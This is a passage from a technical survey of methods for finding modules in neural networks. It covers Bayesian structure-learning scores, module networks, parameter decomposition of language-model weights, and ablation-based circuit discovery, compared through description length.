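Encoding the sixteen heads in twenty tosses takes 16.6 bits with α = 2. Suppose we also know which of two people made each toss, and that one threw ten heads out of ten and the other six out of ten. If the person is a parent of the outcome, encoding the tosses takes 14.2 bits, so the score favors the arrow by 2.4 bits before counting any bits used to encode the arrow. An uninformative parent would lengthen the code, because it divides the same examples among more distributions.

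For continuous variables, the usual choice is BIC with linear relations and Gaussian noise. Leaving out constants, its length in nats is

Σ_i [ (n/2) ln σ̂_i² + (k_i/2) ln n ],

where k_i is the number of parents of variable i and σ̂_i² is the variance that remains after predicting it from them.

Both scores are sums over variables, so changing one variable's parents affects only one term. Greedy equivalence search (GES) uses this property. It starts with no arrows, adds those that improve the score, and then removes any that have become unnecessary. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) explains that, given enough data and the standard assumptions, GES with BDeu finds the right graph for discrete variables up to Markov equivalence. It can't narrow the result further because graphs that imply the same independences have the same score.

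### Module networks

An ordinary Bayesian network gives every variable its own parents and distribution. *Learning Module Networks* (Segal, Pe'er and colleagues, 2005) groups the variables into modules whose members share both. In the paper's example, the share prices of three chip makers depend on Microsoft's in the same way, and those of two computer makers depend on two of the chip makers'. Microsoft has its own module, so the six variables need only three distributions.

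For discrete variables, the score adds up the counts of all variables in a module and uses a BDeu-like formula with one term per module instead of one per variable. The user sets the number of modules. The program starts from a clustering, then alternates between choosing parents for each module and moving variables between modules one at a time. It rejects changes that would create a loop. The score never falls, but the program can stop at a local optimum.

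Segal and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 500 variables in ten planted modules. With 25 or 50 examples, ten modules scored highest. With 100 or more, the score stopped improving at ten modules but did not clearly fall beyond that, so they recommend choosing the smallest number of modules that scores among the best. The score probably plateaus partly because it leaves out the constant that normalises the prior. In a full code with a uniform prior, doubling the number of modules would add one bit per variable, or 500 bits here. With 500 examples, the method recovered 74 per cent of the 2,250 planted links between parents and children.

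Segal and colleagues also analysed the activity of 2,355 yeast genes in 173 experiments. They chose 50 modules for biological plausibility, not by the score. In 42 of the modules, genes with some shared function were significantly overrepresented. The model also predicted new data better than an ordinary Bayesian network did. Genes that respond to the same regulators often serve the same process, so similar behaviour is a good sign of shared function here.

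That sign is less reliable in a neural network. In the divided network, the two absolute-value neurons have the same parent, but one responds to positive numbers and the other to negative ones. Their distributions therefore differ, so a module network would separate them. The exclusive-or neurons also differ from each other, which leaves four modules of one neuron each. The method would be better at finding near-copies, such as those Lange and colleagues found in networks trained with dropout.

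### When the variables are neurons

In a neural network, the order of the layers determines the direction of every arrow, whereas a researcher studying genes has to infer which ones regulate which. The order also prevents loops, so a program can choose each neuron's parents separately. This removes much of the difficulty of structure learning, which *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) describes as NP-hard in general. Without shortcuts, choosing parents still takes a lot of computation, because a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible parent sets.

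Neither BDeu nor Gaussian BIC suits continuous activations well. BDeu requires sorting them into ranges, and five parents with four ranges each have 1,024 joint settings. Gaussian BIC needs no ranges, but the activations of a ReLU neuron that is exactly zero on many inputs are far from Gaussian. Segal and colleagues used regression trees for their continuous data. A regression tree splits the data using a series of yes-or-no tests on the parents and fits a separate Gaussian to each resulting group, so it could treat a neuron's inactive state separately.

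Strong correlations make it hard to tell which of two similar neurons is the parent. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) predicts almost exact relations among nearly indistinguishable variables, such as measurements at neighbouring points on a map. More inputs can help unless the two neurons are exact copies, which score the same on any number of inputs. Suppose a variable equals one neuron's activation plus noise of equal variance, and a second neuron has a correlation of 0.99 with the first. With 1,000 inputs, the true parent's BIC score is better by about 10 nats on average.

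Using more inputs adds arrows to the graph. Under BIC, a parent that removes 1 per cent of the remaining variance is worth including once there are about 640 inputs, and one that removes 0.01 per cent once there are about 117,000. The number of parents therefore depends partly on how many inputs the researcher chooses to use.

### Why exact relations break structure learning

Most structure-learning methods assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows how exact relations violate this assumption. If Y is a noiseless function of X in the chain X → Y → Z, then Y cannot vary once X is known, so it appears unrelated to Z. The PC algorithm deletes a connection whenever it finds such an independence, so it deletes the one between Y and Z.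 It also deletes any connection between X and Z, because those two really are independent given Y, and Z is left with no parent.

*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in US census data. Two of the five variables were annual income and the same income multiplied by a constant. The PC algorithm connected these two to each other and to nothing else, although the other variables included age, sex and occupation.

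In an ordinary feedforward network, every activation is an exact function of the inputs. This makes BIC fail as well, because a parent set that predicts a neuron perfectly leaves no residual variance, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Li, Dai and colleagues add a small constant ξ to the variance to keep the score finite. All perfect parent sets then fit equally well, and the penalty selects the smallest.

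An exhaustive search with a suitable score provably finds the right graph, up to Markov equivalence, if that graph is the unique sparsest one consistent with the independences in the data. The divided network fails this condition. Its graph has four arrows, because the absolute-value output depends on two hidden neurons and both neurons depend on the input number. But the number determines the output by itself, so a sparser graph, with three arrows running from the number to each neuron and directly to the output, fits the data just as well.

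Forbidding arrows that skip a layer doesn't solve the problem for the mixed network. Its absolute-value output uses the private neuron and both shared neurons, but half the absolute difference between the shared neurons gives the same value. A score that allows any function would therefore leave out the private neuron. Allowing only linear functions restores all three parents, but the method then only recovers the weights we already had.

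Exhaustive search is also too slow for large graphs, so Li, Dai and colleagues combine a modified greedy search with an exhaustive one around the exact relations. Their guarantee covers the variables outside those relations and the arrows linking them to the variables inside. In a feedforward network, every hidden neuron and output belongs to an exact relation, so the guarantee doesn't cover the connections between them. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) mentions an earlier remedy, removing all determined variables, but in a feedforward network this would leave only the inputs.

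Studying only some of the neurons makes the others act as noise, but an omitted neuron may affect many of those that remain. Li, Dai and colleagues assume that no such hidden common causes exist. SAE features have a similar problem, since whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct can influence several later features.

Greedy search also has difficulty with the functions that networks compute. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists exclusive-or relations and cancelling paths among the cases where both PC and GES go wrong. If each switch is on half the time, neither one alone gives any information about their exclusive-or, so a search that adds one parent at a time gains nothing by adding either. The mixed network has cancelling paths from the switches to the absolute-value output.

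### Interventions and actual applications

Interventions can resolve some of these ties. In the chain above, varying X while holding Y fixed leaves Z unchanged, but changing Y changes Z. Such experiments are expensive in biology but take a few lines of code in a neural network, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a language model's computation as the causal graph for these interventions. But *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons reveals links to all later neurons, so the resulting graph reproduces the architecture. The paper instead changes the input and lets the effect pass through the unaltered network. Combining interventions with a score is also difficult. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* notes that the interventional version of GES may give the wrong graph even with unlimited data.

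No published study appears to have used BDeu or module networks to find modules in a trained neural network. The closest applications have other aims. *Constructing Deep Neural Networks by Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2018) applies structure learning to the outputs of a network's early layers, but uses the result to design new layers to follow them. In one test the new design reached 99.07 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.75 per cent for three fully connected layers. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses GES with BDeu to learn a graph of concepts, then builds a model on that graph. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) infers a causal graph of the hidden nodes in a trained network, but does so by manipulating weights.

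The case for these scores relies on an analogy with fields such as genetics, where measurements are noisy and nobody knows the connections in advance. In a trained network, however, the measurements are exact and the connections are known. The approach would be more useful if it could find a short approximate description of how groups of features affect each other, but a researcher would then have to decide how much error to allow, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do for SAEs.

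## Decomposing the weights into short descriptions

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the whole network, chosen so that the network needs only a few parts for any one input. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, describes only the results that the weights produce. Three parameter decomposition methods appeared between January 2025 and April 2026, and the latest works on a small language model.

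### Why split the weights into a sum

Two neurons in the mixed network contribute to both of its tasks, so no grouping of neurons separates the tasks, but we can separate them by dividing the weights. We make two copies of the network, delete the exclusive-or weights from one and the absolute-value weights from the other, and keep the neurons' constants in both. Each copy still computes its remaining output correctly, and the two sets of weights add up to the original weights.

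Every weight in this example belongs to one job. A sum can also split a single weight of 0.7 into 0.5 for one part and 0.2 for another, which no grouping can do. If we write all of a network's weights as one long vector, each part is a vector of the same length, called a parameter component. A component can include pieces of several layers or attention heads, and there can be more components than neurons, as superposition requires.

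Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that a network's parameter vector is the natural place to look for its mechanisms because training encodes them there. Any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways, so they use description length to choose among the sums.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The method assumes that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. If some of the weights store the fact that the sky is blue, deleting them should not change the network's output on a sentence about something else. A sender can therefore describe what the network did on one input by listing only the components it used.

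The cost of listing a component depends on its rank. A rank-one matrix reads how strongly one direction is present in the incoming activations and writes another direction in proportion. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number that will do. For each component in use, Braun and colleagues count log₂ C bits to name it, where C is the number of components, and α bits for each rank-one piece in it. The description of one input therefore takes

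L = Σ (log₂ C + α · r_c)

bits. The sum runs over the components in use, and r_c is the rank of component c, added up over all layers.

Pieces in the same component share a name, which takes 10 bits to state when there are 1,024 components. With α = 5, joining two rank-one pieces saves 10 bits on an input that uses both, but adds 5 bits on an input that uses only one. Pieces therefore belong together if the network mostly uses them together. In the derivation, α is the number of bits needed to state how much a piece affected the output, but in practice the user sets it.

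Gradient descent cannot minimise L directly, because the number of components in use and their ranks change in whole steps. The program minimises three substitutes:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss takes two passes. The program first uses gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It then runs the network with only the k most influential components and measures how far the output moves.
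- The simplicity loss takes the singular values of the components in use, which are the strengths of their rank-one pieces, and adds them up after raising each to a power below 1. This penalises many weak pieces more than a few strong ones, so it lowers the rank.

The code does not count the bits needed to state the components. The same omission would let a lookup table beat a sparse autoencoder, and requiring the components to add up to the weights does not rule out such tricks. In a counterexample from Braun and colleagues, the components are small expert networks, one per task, that work quite differently from the target network, plus a last component equal to whatever is left over. These components sum to the target, and each task needs only one of them, but they reveal nothing about how the target works.

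To exclude such cases, they require that removing any combination of the unused components, partly or wholly, leaves the output unchanged. The leftover component fails this test, because switching it halfway on would ruin the expert's answer. But testing every combination would take far too long, and the gradient estimates are only a rough substitute.

The method recovered planted mechanisms in several toy networks, but only within a narrow range of settings. Each component is as large as the network, so storing a thousand components takes a thousand times as much memory as storing the network.

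### Random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the memory needed by working with subcomponents, rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, while storing the full matrix takes about 2.4 million. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, so the method can still handle superposition.

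They also replace the gradient estimates with actual ablations. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on the current input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number, called a mask, drawn uniformly between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on, one with g = 0.95 can lose at most 5 per cent of its strength, and one with g = 0 can lose all of it.

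Two losses push g in opposite directions. One penalises the sum of all the importances, each raised to a power p, which pushes them towards zero. The other measures how far the masks change the network's output. It keeps g from falling too low, because the masks would then randomly weaken subcomponents that the network needs. A second version of this loss masks one layer at a time to reduce noise. The faithfulness loss is unchanged.

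The newer method doesn't require guessing k. Bushnaq and colleagues blame a badly chosen k for an error in one of the earlier toy decompositions. The newer method also drops the simplicity loss, since every subcomponent already has rank one, and so avoids the earlier method's tendency to make components too small. But a mechanism may need several subcomponents in different layers, and the 2025 paper has no procedure for grouping them, though the groups were obvious in its toy networks.

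Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this method to the language model GPT-2 Small, using just two sentences. One was about Kobe Bryant and basketball, and the other was about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 subcomponents in use. Two of them responded only to Bryant's first and last name, and removing their directions from the original weights made "basketball" much less likely while hardly affecting the golf sentence.

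The model leaves most of its weights unused on two sentences, and training can turn the idle subcomponents into a smaller circuit that the original model never had. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replace only a random subset of the layers at each step, so that an invented circuit cannot rely on all its parts being present. The low number of subcomponents is still hard to interpret, because an attention head with none in use attends equally to all tokens instead of switching off.

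### Worst-case ablation

Random masks seldom hit the most damaging combination. After training a decomposition with random masks alone, Bushnaq and colleagues could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. Their adversarial parameter decomposition, published in April 2026, therefore searches for damaging masks during training. Each mask has the form

m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r lies between 0 and 1. The program draws r at random for one loss, as before. For a second loss it adjusts r by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible.

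This stricter test matters for combining explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the network's output on one sentence and a second set explains its output on another. If the explanations are compatible, a network with both sets switched on should still give the right output on both sentences. Passing the weaker test, in which everything else is switched off, does not guarantee this.

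A completely free adversary would be too strict, though. Under superposition, unused circuits add a little noise to the output, which mostly cancels. If a hundred circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.1. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions raises it to about 0.5, although the network was not using any of these circuits. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same r for every input in a batch, so it has to find a systematic fault instead of exploiting the noise on one input. Training uses an adversary that needs less compute, because it keeps its values of r from one batch to the next and improves them a few steps at a time.

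The remainder of a weight matrix after subtracting its subcomponents is treated as an extra component with an importance fixed at 0, so the parts add up exactly to the weights. Because the masks may remove this remainder at any time, training discourages leaving anything important in it, and a further loss keeps it small.

The last addition is a frequency penalty. Two unrelated circuits can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix, and the importance penalty does not favor separating them. If the network uses one circuit at 500 positions in a batch and the other at 500 different positions, the importance penalty counts 1,000 uses whether or not the circuits share a subcomponent. The frequency penalty multiplies the uses of each subcomponent by log₂(1 + uses). This gives a total of 9,967 for one shared subcomponent and 8,969 for two separate ones, so separating the circuits lowers the penalty.

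Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm in terms of description length. A rounding error in a subcomponent does damage every time the network uses it, so frequently used subcomponents need more precision. If the damage grows with the square of the error, each number needs about ½ log₂ f bits for f uses, plus a constant. BIC applies the same penalty to a parameter fitted to f examples. Bushnaq and colleagues settled on the formula largely by trial and error, and came up with this argument partly afterward.

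### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and feedforward matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents. The decomposition used 9,972 of these, with an average of 205 used at each position in a text.

The table gives the model's prediction loss with different parts switched on. The last column shows how far the original model was through its training when it had the same loss.

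| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents that are supposed to suffice at a position only match a model that had finished about an eighth of its training. Random masks give a better result. They leave the "unimportant" subcomponents half on, so those subcomponents must still contribute something.

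The decomposition greatly shortens the description of the weights needed at a single position, but it may not shorten the description of the whole network. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to describe, depending on its matrix, so the 205 needed at a single position take between 0.3 and 0.8 million, or 1 to 3 per cent of the number of decomposed weights. All 9,972 subcomponents together take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights. Predicting which subcomponents matter also requires a separate transformer, which by the dimensions given has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model.

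The decomposition withstands a weak adversarial search for damaging masks but not a strong one. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the masks changed the output using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They suspect that better training could make the decomposition substantially more robust, but they are not sure how robust it needs to be. They suggest that it should withstand the ablations a researcher would realistically want to perform.

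The subcomponents seem to have recognisable roles. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second attention layer together direct attention to recent tokens, and both have weights in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

An example with angle brackets shows why the choice of masks matters. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that explains this prediction. Fourteen were enough when everything else was switched off, but the same 14 failed completely when the masks were chosen adversarially. The adversarial search kept a much larger set, including subcomponents that carry information out of the second attention layer. Ablating these in the original model cut the probability to 0.015, so the model does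 depend on them.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed other predictions less. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples disturbed predictions on nearby text less than the edit did, but disturbed predictions on other text more. They call the example cherry-picked, because the model happened to have subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

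### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is the transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and predicts a feedforward block's output from the block's input. Its features are called latents. A per-layer transcoder replaces one block, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feedforward blocks at once and measured the rise in prediction loss. The parameter decomposition raised the loss less than both kinds of transcoder did for a given number of active parts, and also for a given number of active parameters. The decomposition had an advantage in this comparison, because they had trained it to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders only to reproduce each block's output.

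They then also trained transcoders on the final output, giving each one either the original model's clean activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders tested on the same kind of activations they were trained on, and on the other kind.

| Method | Test matches training | Test does not match |
|---|---|---|
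| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 in both tests | – |

Under matched conditions, the transcoders can therefore reconstruct the output better. With 16 latents active per layer, those trained on clean activations raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the decomposition. But the transcoders fail badly when the conditions change, which suggests that they learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of copying what each block does. A compression score based only on the number of active parts and the output error would not detect this. The decomposition's parts, in contrast, still work in combinations it was not specifically trained on, but a short description length does not guarantee this, so it is added as a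 separate requirement.

The same requirement should prevent feature splitting. Suppose the program replaces one mechanism with many narrow copies, each suited to one kind of input, and marks only one copy as important at a time. The masks will often switch on some of the other copies, and the output will then be too large and point in the wrong direction.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared small and large dictionaries, counting two parts as a match if the directions they write have a cosine similarity above 0.5. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57.0 per cent of the latents had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large. With the same eightfold difference in size, 2.7 per cent of subcomponents had more than one match.

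The second figure may be low partly because subcomponents from different runs often do not match at all. Even two runs that differ only in their random starting point agree just moderately. The number of subcomponents in use is better evidence. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers raised the number available from half to four times that of the main run, while the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the transcoder. The subcomponent counts use a stricter definition of use than the figure of 9,972.

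### Grouping subcomponents by description length

Subcomponents are much smaller than modules in the usual sense, and each belongs to a single matrix. To assemble them into parameter components, Bushnaq and colleagues use almost the same code as Braun and colleagues. They first round every importance to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.01, and treat a group as active wherever at least one of its subcomponents is. For k groups, the cost is

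L = Σ s_i (log₂ k + α · r_i),

where s_i is the number of positions at which group i is active and r_i is the number of subcomponents in it.

The two terms apply to different readers. A reader who already has the full list of groups needs only log₂ k bits to identify each active one. A reader who wants to understand a single position without that list has to receive the contents of the active groups, which takes more bits for larger groups. The description length again excludes the full list, on the grounds that it is sent only once.

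The search starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. Merging groups i and j changes the cost by

ΔL = (S − s_i − s_j) · log₂((k − 1)/k) + s_ij · log₂(k − 1) − (s_i + s_j) · log₂ k + α · [s_ij (r_i + r_j) − s_i r_i − s_j r_j],

where S is the sum of all the s_i. The first term is the saving for all the other groups, whose names become slightly shorter. The next two replace the old names of i and j with one new name, and the last accounts for the larger contents of the merged group.

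The formula is correct only if s_ij is the number of positions where *either* group is active, since the merged group is active at all of them. But the paper defines s_ij as the number where *both* are active. The table shows the effect of this difference for 1,000 groups of one subcomponent each, all active at 100 positions, with α = 1.

| Positions where both groups are active | ΔL if s_ij means "either" | ΔL if s_ij means "both" |
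|---|---|---|
| 0 | +56 | −2,337 |
| 50 | −543 | −1,739 |
| 100 | −1,141 | −1,141 |

Merging should save most when the two groups are always active together, and it does if the definition uses "either". With "both", the order is reversed, and merging saves most when the groups are never active together. The mistake is probably only in the written definition, because the paper's rule of thumb for choosing α follows from "either" and not from "both".

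Always making the best available merge can lead to a poor grouping later, so the program chooses merges partly at random. It ranks all pairs from the lowest ΔL to the highest and picks the pair in place J, counting from 0, with probability proportional to e^(−γJ). With γ = 0.2, it picks the best pair 18 per cent of the time and one of the best five 63 per cent of the time. It keeps merging until one group is left. The researchers then return to the step at which ΔL changed from negative to positive and keep the groups from that step.

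This rule determines the number of groups from the data. It is slightly incomplete, because random merges can make ΔL cross zero more than once and the paper does not specify which crossing to use. The search also cannot remove a subcomponent from a group after a bad merge, which Peixoto's block-model search can do.

A more basic limitation is that minimizing description length groups subcomponents by when the network uses them, not by what they do. The mixed network needs the weights leading to both of its outputs on practically every input. Merging subcomponents that are always active together shortens the description, whatever the value of α, so this clustering would join the two jobs even though they are easy to separate in the weights. It can distinguish jobs only if the network sometimes does one without the other.

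The clustering also compares activity only at the same position in the text. An induction head attends to an earlier token, so its query and key subcomponents may never be active at the same position, in which case their activity would give no basis for grouping them.

One group found by the clustering joins a subcomponent in the second attention layer with two in the third, all of them important mainly on opening angle brackets. A single function spread over two layers is the kind of part one would hope to find. But Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clustering, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually, and they did not tune it carefully. So the step that would combine subcomponents into modules has the least evidence behind it.

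Clustering after training also makes the training requirement stricter than necessary. During training, the masks vary every subcomponent separately, even those later grouped into one component, but the output only needs to be preserved when the whole component varies as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues think that grouping during training might allow shorter descriptions, but they do not know how much difference it would make.

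### Short parameters and short computations

All three methods minimise the length of a description of the weights in use. Bushnaq and colleagues call this length "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation, which is what a researcher wants to shorten. Two subcomponents take the same number of bits to describe whether they write to the same neurons or to entirely different ones. But when they write to the same neurons, the neurons' nonlinear response can make the effect of one subcomponent depend on the other, and a list of the subcomponents in use does not describe that dependence. The researchers' graphs of individual predictions have the same gap, because they show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another but do not contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

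Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity because it depends on how the network is divided into layers. A mechanism that takes one rank-one matrix in one network may be spread over two layers in another and count as two pieces. Braun and colleagues suggest that some version of the refined local learning coefficient, which Wang and colleagues applied to attention heads, might measure simplicity without this dependence. They describe the idea as speculative, and the 2026 method still uses rank.

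## Finding parts by ablation

Parameter decomposition uses ablation to check a description of the weights, but an older line of work uses ablation without any such description. The researcher chooses a behaviour, removes pieces of the network, and keeps the pieces that the behaviour depends on.

The simplest version removes one unit or group at a time and ranks them by the damage each removal causes. In language models, the usual measure of damage is the drop in the margin between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. Many studies use the same test case, indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". GPT-2 Small can do this, and Li and colleagues compared their clusters with its 26-head circuit for the task.

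### Learning a mask for each task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for a whole set of weights at once. They froze a trained network, chose a subtask, and gave every weight a mask of 0 or 1. Gradient descent cannot adjust a binary mask, so it adjusts the probability of keeping each weight, and every training step samples masks from these probabilities. The loss is the subtask error plus a penalty, with strength α, that lowers the probability of keeping weights the subtask does not need. Weights whose final probability is above one half form the module for that subtask.

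Masking weights instead of neurons helps when two jobs share neurons but no connections, as in the mixed network. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires that two functions can share while relying on different weights.

In one experiment, networks learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The masks revealed a separate adder for each pair, although a network could solve the task with one adder used twice. In a feedforward network, the weights for the first pair alone gave 100 per cent accuracy on that pair and 1 per cent, the level of chance, on the other. Deleting those weights cut accuracy on the first pair to 20 per cent and left accuracy on the second at 94 per cent. In another experiment, a network added or multiplied the same inputs depending on a switch. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two operations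 shared weights mainly near the inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

### Pruning edges to leave a circuit

In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so every component has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 feedforward blocks, but about 32,000 edges.

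*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates the search for a circuit among these edges. It needs prompts that elicit the behaviour and corrupted versions that do not. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it tries cutting each incoming edge in turn by replacing what the edge carries with what it carries on the corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the original predictions by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays cut. On a task where GPT-2 Small completes a range of years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

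ACDC is now mostly of historical interest. It tests edges one at a time, and the model CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million of them (*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, 2024). Its circuits were also the least accurate in a comparison in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), and on indirect object identification they did about as well as random circuits.

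Edge attribution patching is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of cutting every edge at once. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that it can miss interactions between components because it assumes that effects are linear. A variant with integrated gradients averages the estimate over several steps between the two prompts. Edge Pruning instead learns masks like those of Csordás and colleagues, but for edges. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) masks whole components and single neurons, which takes 3 to 11 times less memory than masking edges.

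### An edge penalty as a code

A learned mask with an edge penalty is a crude two-part code. The first part lists the edges to keep, and the second corrects the outputs that the circuit gets wrong. There are about 2^6,400 ways to choose 1,000 edges out of 32,000, so specifying one such set takes about 6,400 bits. Specifying ACDC's 68 edges takes about 700 bits.

A fixed penalty per edge corresponds to a prior in which each edge belongs to the circuit independently with probability q. Including an edge then takes log₂((1 − q)/q) more bits than leaving it out. With q = 1/32, the difference is 4.95 bits, and describing a circuit of 1,000 edges again takes about 6,400 bits in total.

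Suppose the circuit's predictions differ from the network's by an average KL divergence of D bits. Using the circuit to encode n outputs sampled from the network then takes nD extra bits. For a circuit of k edges, the quantity to minimise is

4.95k + nD,

or, after dividing by n, the error D plus a penalty of 4.95/n per edge. The penalty weight therefore sets the exchange rate between bits and output error. A weight of 0.001 bits is right for someone who has to encode about 5,000 outputs. ACDC's threshold has the same role, and τ = 0.01 nats corresponds to about 340 outputs. As before, the researcher chooses n, so no data fix this rate.

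The code is crude because its receiver must already have the whole network, both to run the chosen edges and to calculate what the cut edges carry. It also uses the same number of bits for every edge, so minimising the code length does not favour a circuit that coincides with a compact module over one with the same number of edges scattered across the network.

### Current results

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing such methods. The benchmark uses four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, on tasks that include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each method, it builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network to all of it. It replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a paired prompt, then measures the share of the original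 margin that the circuit recovers.

The benchmark's performance ratio is the average share across sizes, and higher is better. Its circuit-model distance is how far the share is from 1, on average, so 0 is best. In the first results, attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. On indirect object identification, the method's circuit-model distance was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

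Later methods have greatly raised the performance ratio. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), averaging the scores of several methods raised it from 1.85 to 2.43 for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The leader in September 2026 was *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), with an average of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. It trains a mask without a sparsity penalty. Each training step draws a circuit size at random and adjusts the components' scores so that the top-scoring ones perform well at that size. One run therefore gives circuits of every size, and the researcher can see the whole trade-off between size and error before choosing an exchange rate.

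But a circuit that copied the network perfectly would have a performance ratio of 1. At a ratio of 5.6, the circuits' outputs favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full network's do. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such overshoot raises the score. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) instead measured the distance from the full network's performance, which is 1 for a circuit that recovers nothing. Matryoshka attribution averaged about 0.92 and their own method, JuntaLearner, about 0.24. A description-length score would favour the smaller distance, since exaggerated outputs need correcting just as weak ones do.

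JuntaLearner looks for sets of attention heads that do the most damage when removed together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with other methods on fifteen combinations of model and task, giving more weight to small circuits. In the table below, a value of 1 means that the circuit alone keeps the whole behaviour (first column) or that removing it does as much damage as removing all the heads (second column).

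| Method | Kept by the circuit alone | Lost without the circuit | Lost, minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact ablation, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

On average, JuntaLearner is hardly better than removing heads one at a time, though on Llama-3.1 8B it takes about 15 minutes instead of 97. The last column is the most relevant to modules, because removing a module for one task should not harm the others. Matryoshka attribution does well in the first column but much worse in the last, so its circuits reproduce a behaviour partly with heads that other tasks also depend on.

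### What a causal test adds

A short description of a network's weights or activations can use groups that the network does not depend on. Ablating a part and measuring the effect gives direct evidence of whether the network uses it. Hod and colleagues lesioned clusters and found no distinct role for most of them, which they could not have learned from the clusters' connections alone.

The researcher still has to name the behaviour in advance. Testing ten behaviours produces ten overlapping lists of components, and many components may be on none of them. The procedure has no rule for how many behaviours to test, or for whether a head on three lists belongs to one module, all three or a separate shared one. A researcher using a compression criterion can answer these questions by comparing the total description lengths of different ways to divide the network.

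### What to put in place of the missing part

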